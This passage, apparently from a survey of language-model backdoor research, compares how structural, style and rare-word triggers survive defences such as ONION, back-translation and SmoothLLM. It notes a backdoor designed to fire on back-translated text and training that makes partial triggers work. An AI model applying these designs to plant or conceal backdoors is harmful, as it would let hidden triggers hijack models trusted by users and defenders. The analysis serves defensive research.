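ONION had almost no effect on the structural trigger because the trigger adds no odd word to delete. The rewritten sentences had an average perplexity of 187, lower than the 224 of ordinary reviews, whereas those with an inserted rare word averaged 302. Back-translation changes many words but often keeps the order of clauses. Only the defence aimed at sentence structure substantially weakened this trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points. Qi, Li and colleagues consider both forms of rewording impractical for that reason.

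*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reported a different ranking, with the fixed-sentence trigger more effective than the structural one after back-translation through Chinese. Back-translation lowered the structural trigger's ASR by 29 to 34 points, compared with 6.5 in the table above. The results may depend on the translation system, since one that rearranges clauses more freely would break the structural trigger more often. In the 2023 clean-label study, which used a rare phrase as the trigger, back-translation through French cut the ASR from 100% to 42.2% on SST-2 and to 22.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

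An attacker can design a backdoor that the defence itself triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes one that responds to the formal wording that back-translation tends to produce. A defender who back-translates every input might then activate the backdoor on clean text.

### Triggers that also fool untampered models

Some attacks rewrite text in the style of poetry or the Bible and use that style as the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes these triggers as strongly resistant to ONION. But if something other than the trigger was causing the errors, a high attack success rate (ASR) after preprocessing doesn't show that the trigger survived.

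In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave the same triggered sentences to clean and backdoored models. On SST-2, a rare-word trigger made a clean BERT model give the attacker's label 8.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the backdoored model. The figures were 25.5% and 98.2% for a sentence-structure trigger, and 79.5% and 93.4% for a poetry-style trigger, so planting the backdoor added only about 14 percentage points for the poetry style.

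Shen and colleagues give two reasons why a clean model may assign the attacker's label to a rewritten sentence. The sentence can be unlike anything in the training data, and rewriting sometimes changes the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. If the meaning is unchanged, a rewritten sentence that fools a clean model is an adversarial example by the usual definition. Much of the apparent robustness of style triggers may therefore have nothing to do with a backdoor.

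The same check matters for the structural trigger. Its ASR of 62% after rewriting includes some sentences that a clean model would also misclassify, so the defence probably disabled the trigger more often than that figure suggests.

### Partial and altered triggers

Rewording a text may leave only part of a trigger or replace it with something similar. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*) trained small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma to misclassify text that contained a certain two-word name. On Llama, the full name had an attack success rate of 86.8%, compared with 42.7% for the first word alone, 40.8% for the second, and about 20% for an unrelated name that was not a trigger. Each word alone therefore kept roughly a third of the full name's effect above that 20% baseline. Reversing the two words also weakened the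 trigger considerably, and replacing one with a similar word weakened it but left it partly effective.

The attacker can increase this tolerance during training. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues also trained the model on names with similar internal representations, the first word alone reached 70.9%. Less similar names gave almost no benefit (43.0%). Training an image backdoor on shifted copies of its trigger has a similar effect.

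*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within a prompt made very little difference, and that words the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful responses. Many image patches, by contrast, fail when shifted by a few pixels.

How far a backdoor generalises seems to depend on the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. When the trigger contained one rare token, the model relied on that token and responded to a range of similar strings. A trigger without such a token worked less often (79% against 100%) and generalised only to close variants. A paraphraser would probably disable the second kind more easily, but the study did not test this.

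### Comparing similar kinds of text

Backdoor triggers and adversarial prompts that resemble each other mostly respond to preprocessing in the same way. GCG suffixes and rare-word triggers are both improbable text, so a defender can often find and delete them. Jain and colleagues caught essentially every GCG suffix with a perplexity filter, although it also rejected nearly one in ten ordinary prompts. Fluent jailbreaks and structural triggers both pass such filters and often survive rewording. Comparing GCG suffixes with structural triggers would therefore make backdoors look far more robust than adversarial prompts, while comparing fluent jailbreaks with rare-word triggers would suggest the opposite.

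Rewording may be an exception. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna, while the rare-word trigger still had an ASR of about 50% after back-translation. These results favour the claim that triggers are more robust, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and rewording systems. A translation system may also copy an unknown word unchanged, whereas a paraphraser would drop a line of gibberish.

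None of these studies applies the same transformation to both types of attack on the same model. *UniGuardian* (2025) proposes a single method for detecting backdoor and adversarial attacks on language models, but detecting an attack is a different task from removing it.

Random character changes would be a good place to start, since Robey and colleagues tested their defense, SmoothLLM, only on jailbreaks. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. If it changes 10% of the characters, a two-letter trigger word remains intact in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the copies, so the attacker would almost always win a vote over ten. A 95-character adversarial suffix would have about nine characters changed in a typical copy. SmoothLLM would therefore probably fail against a short trigger word, but because of the word's length,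 not because someone trained the model to respond to it.
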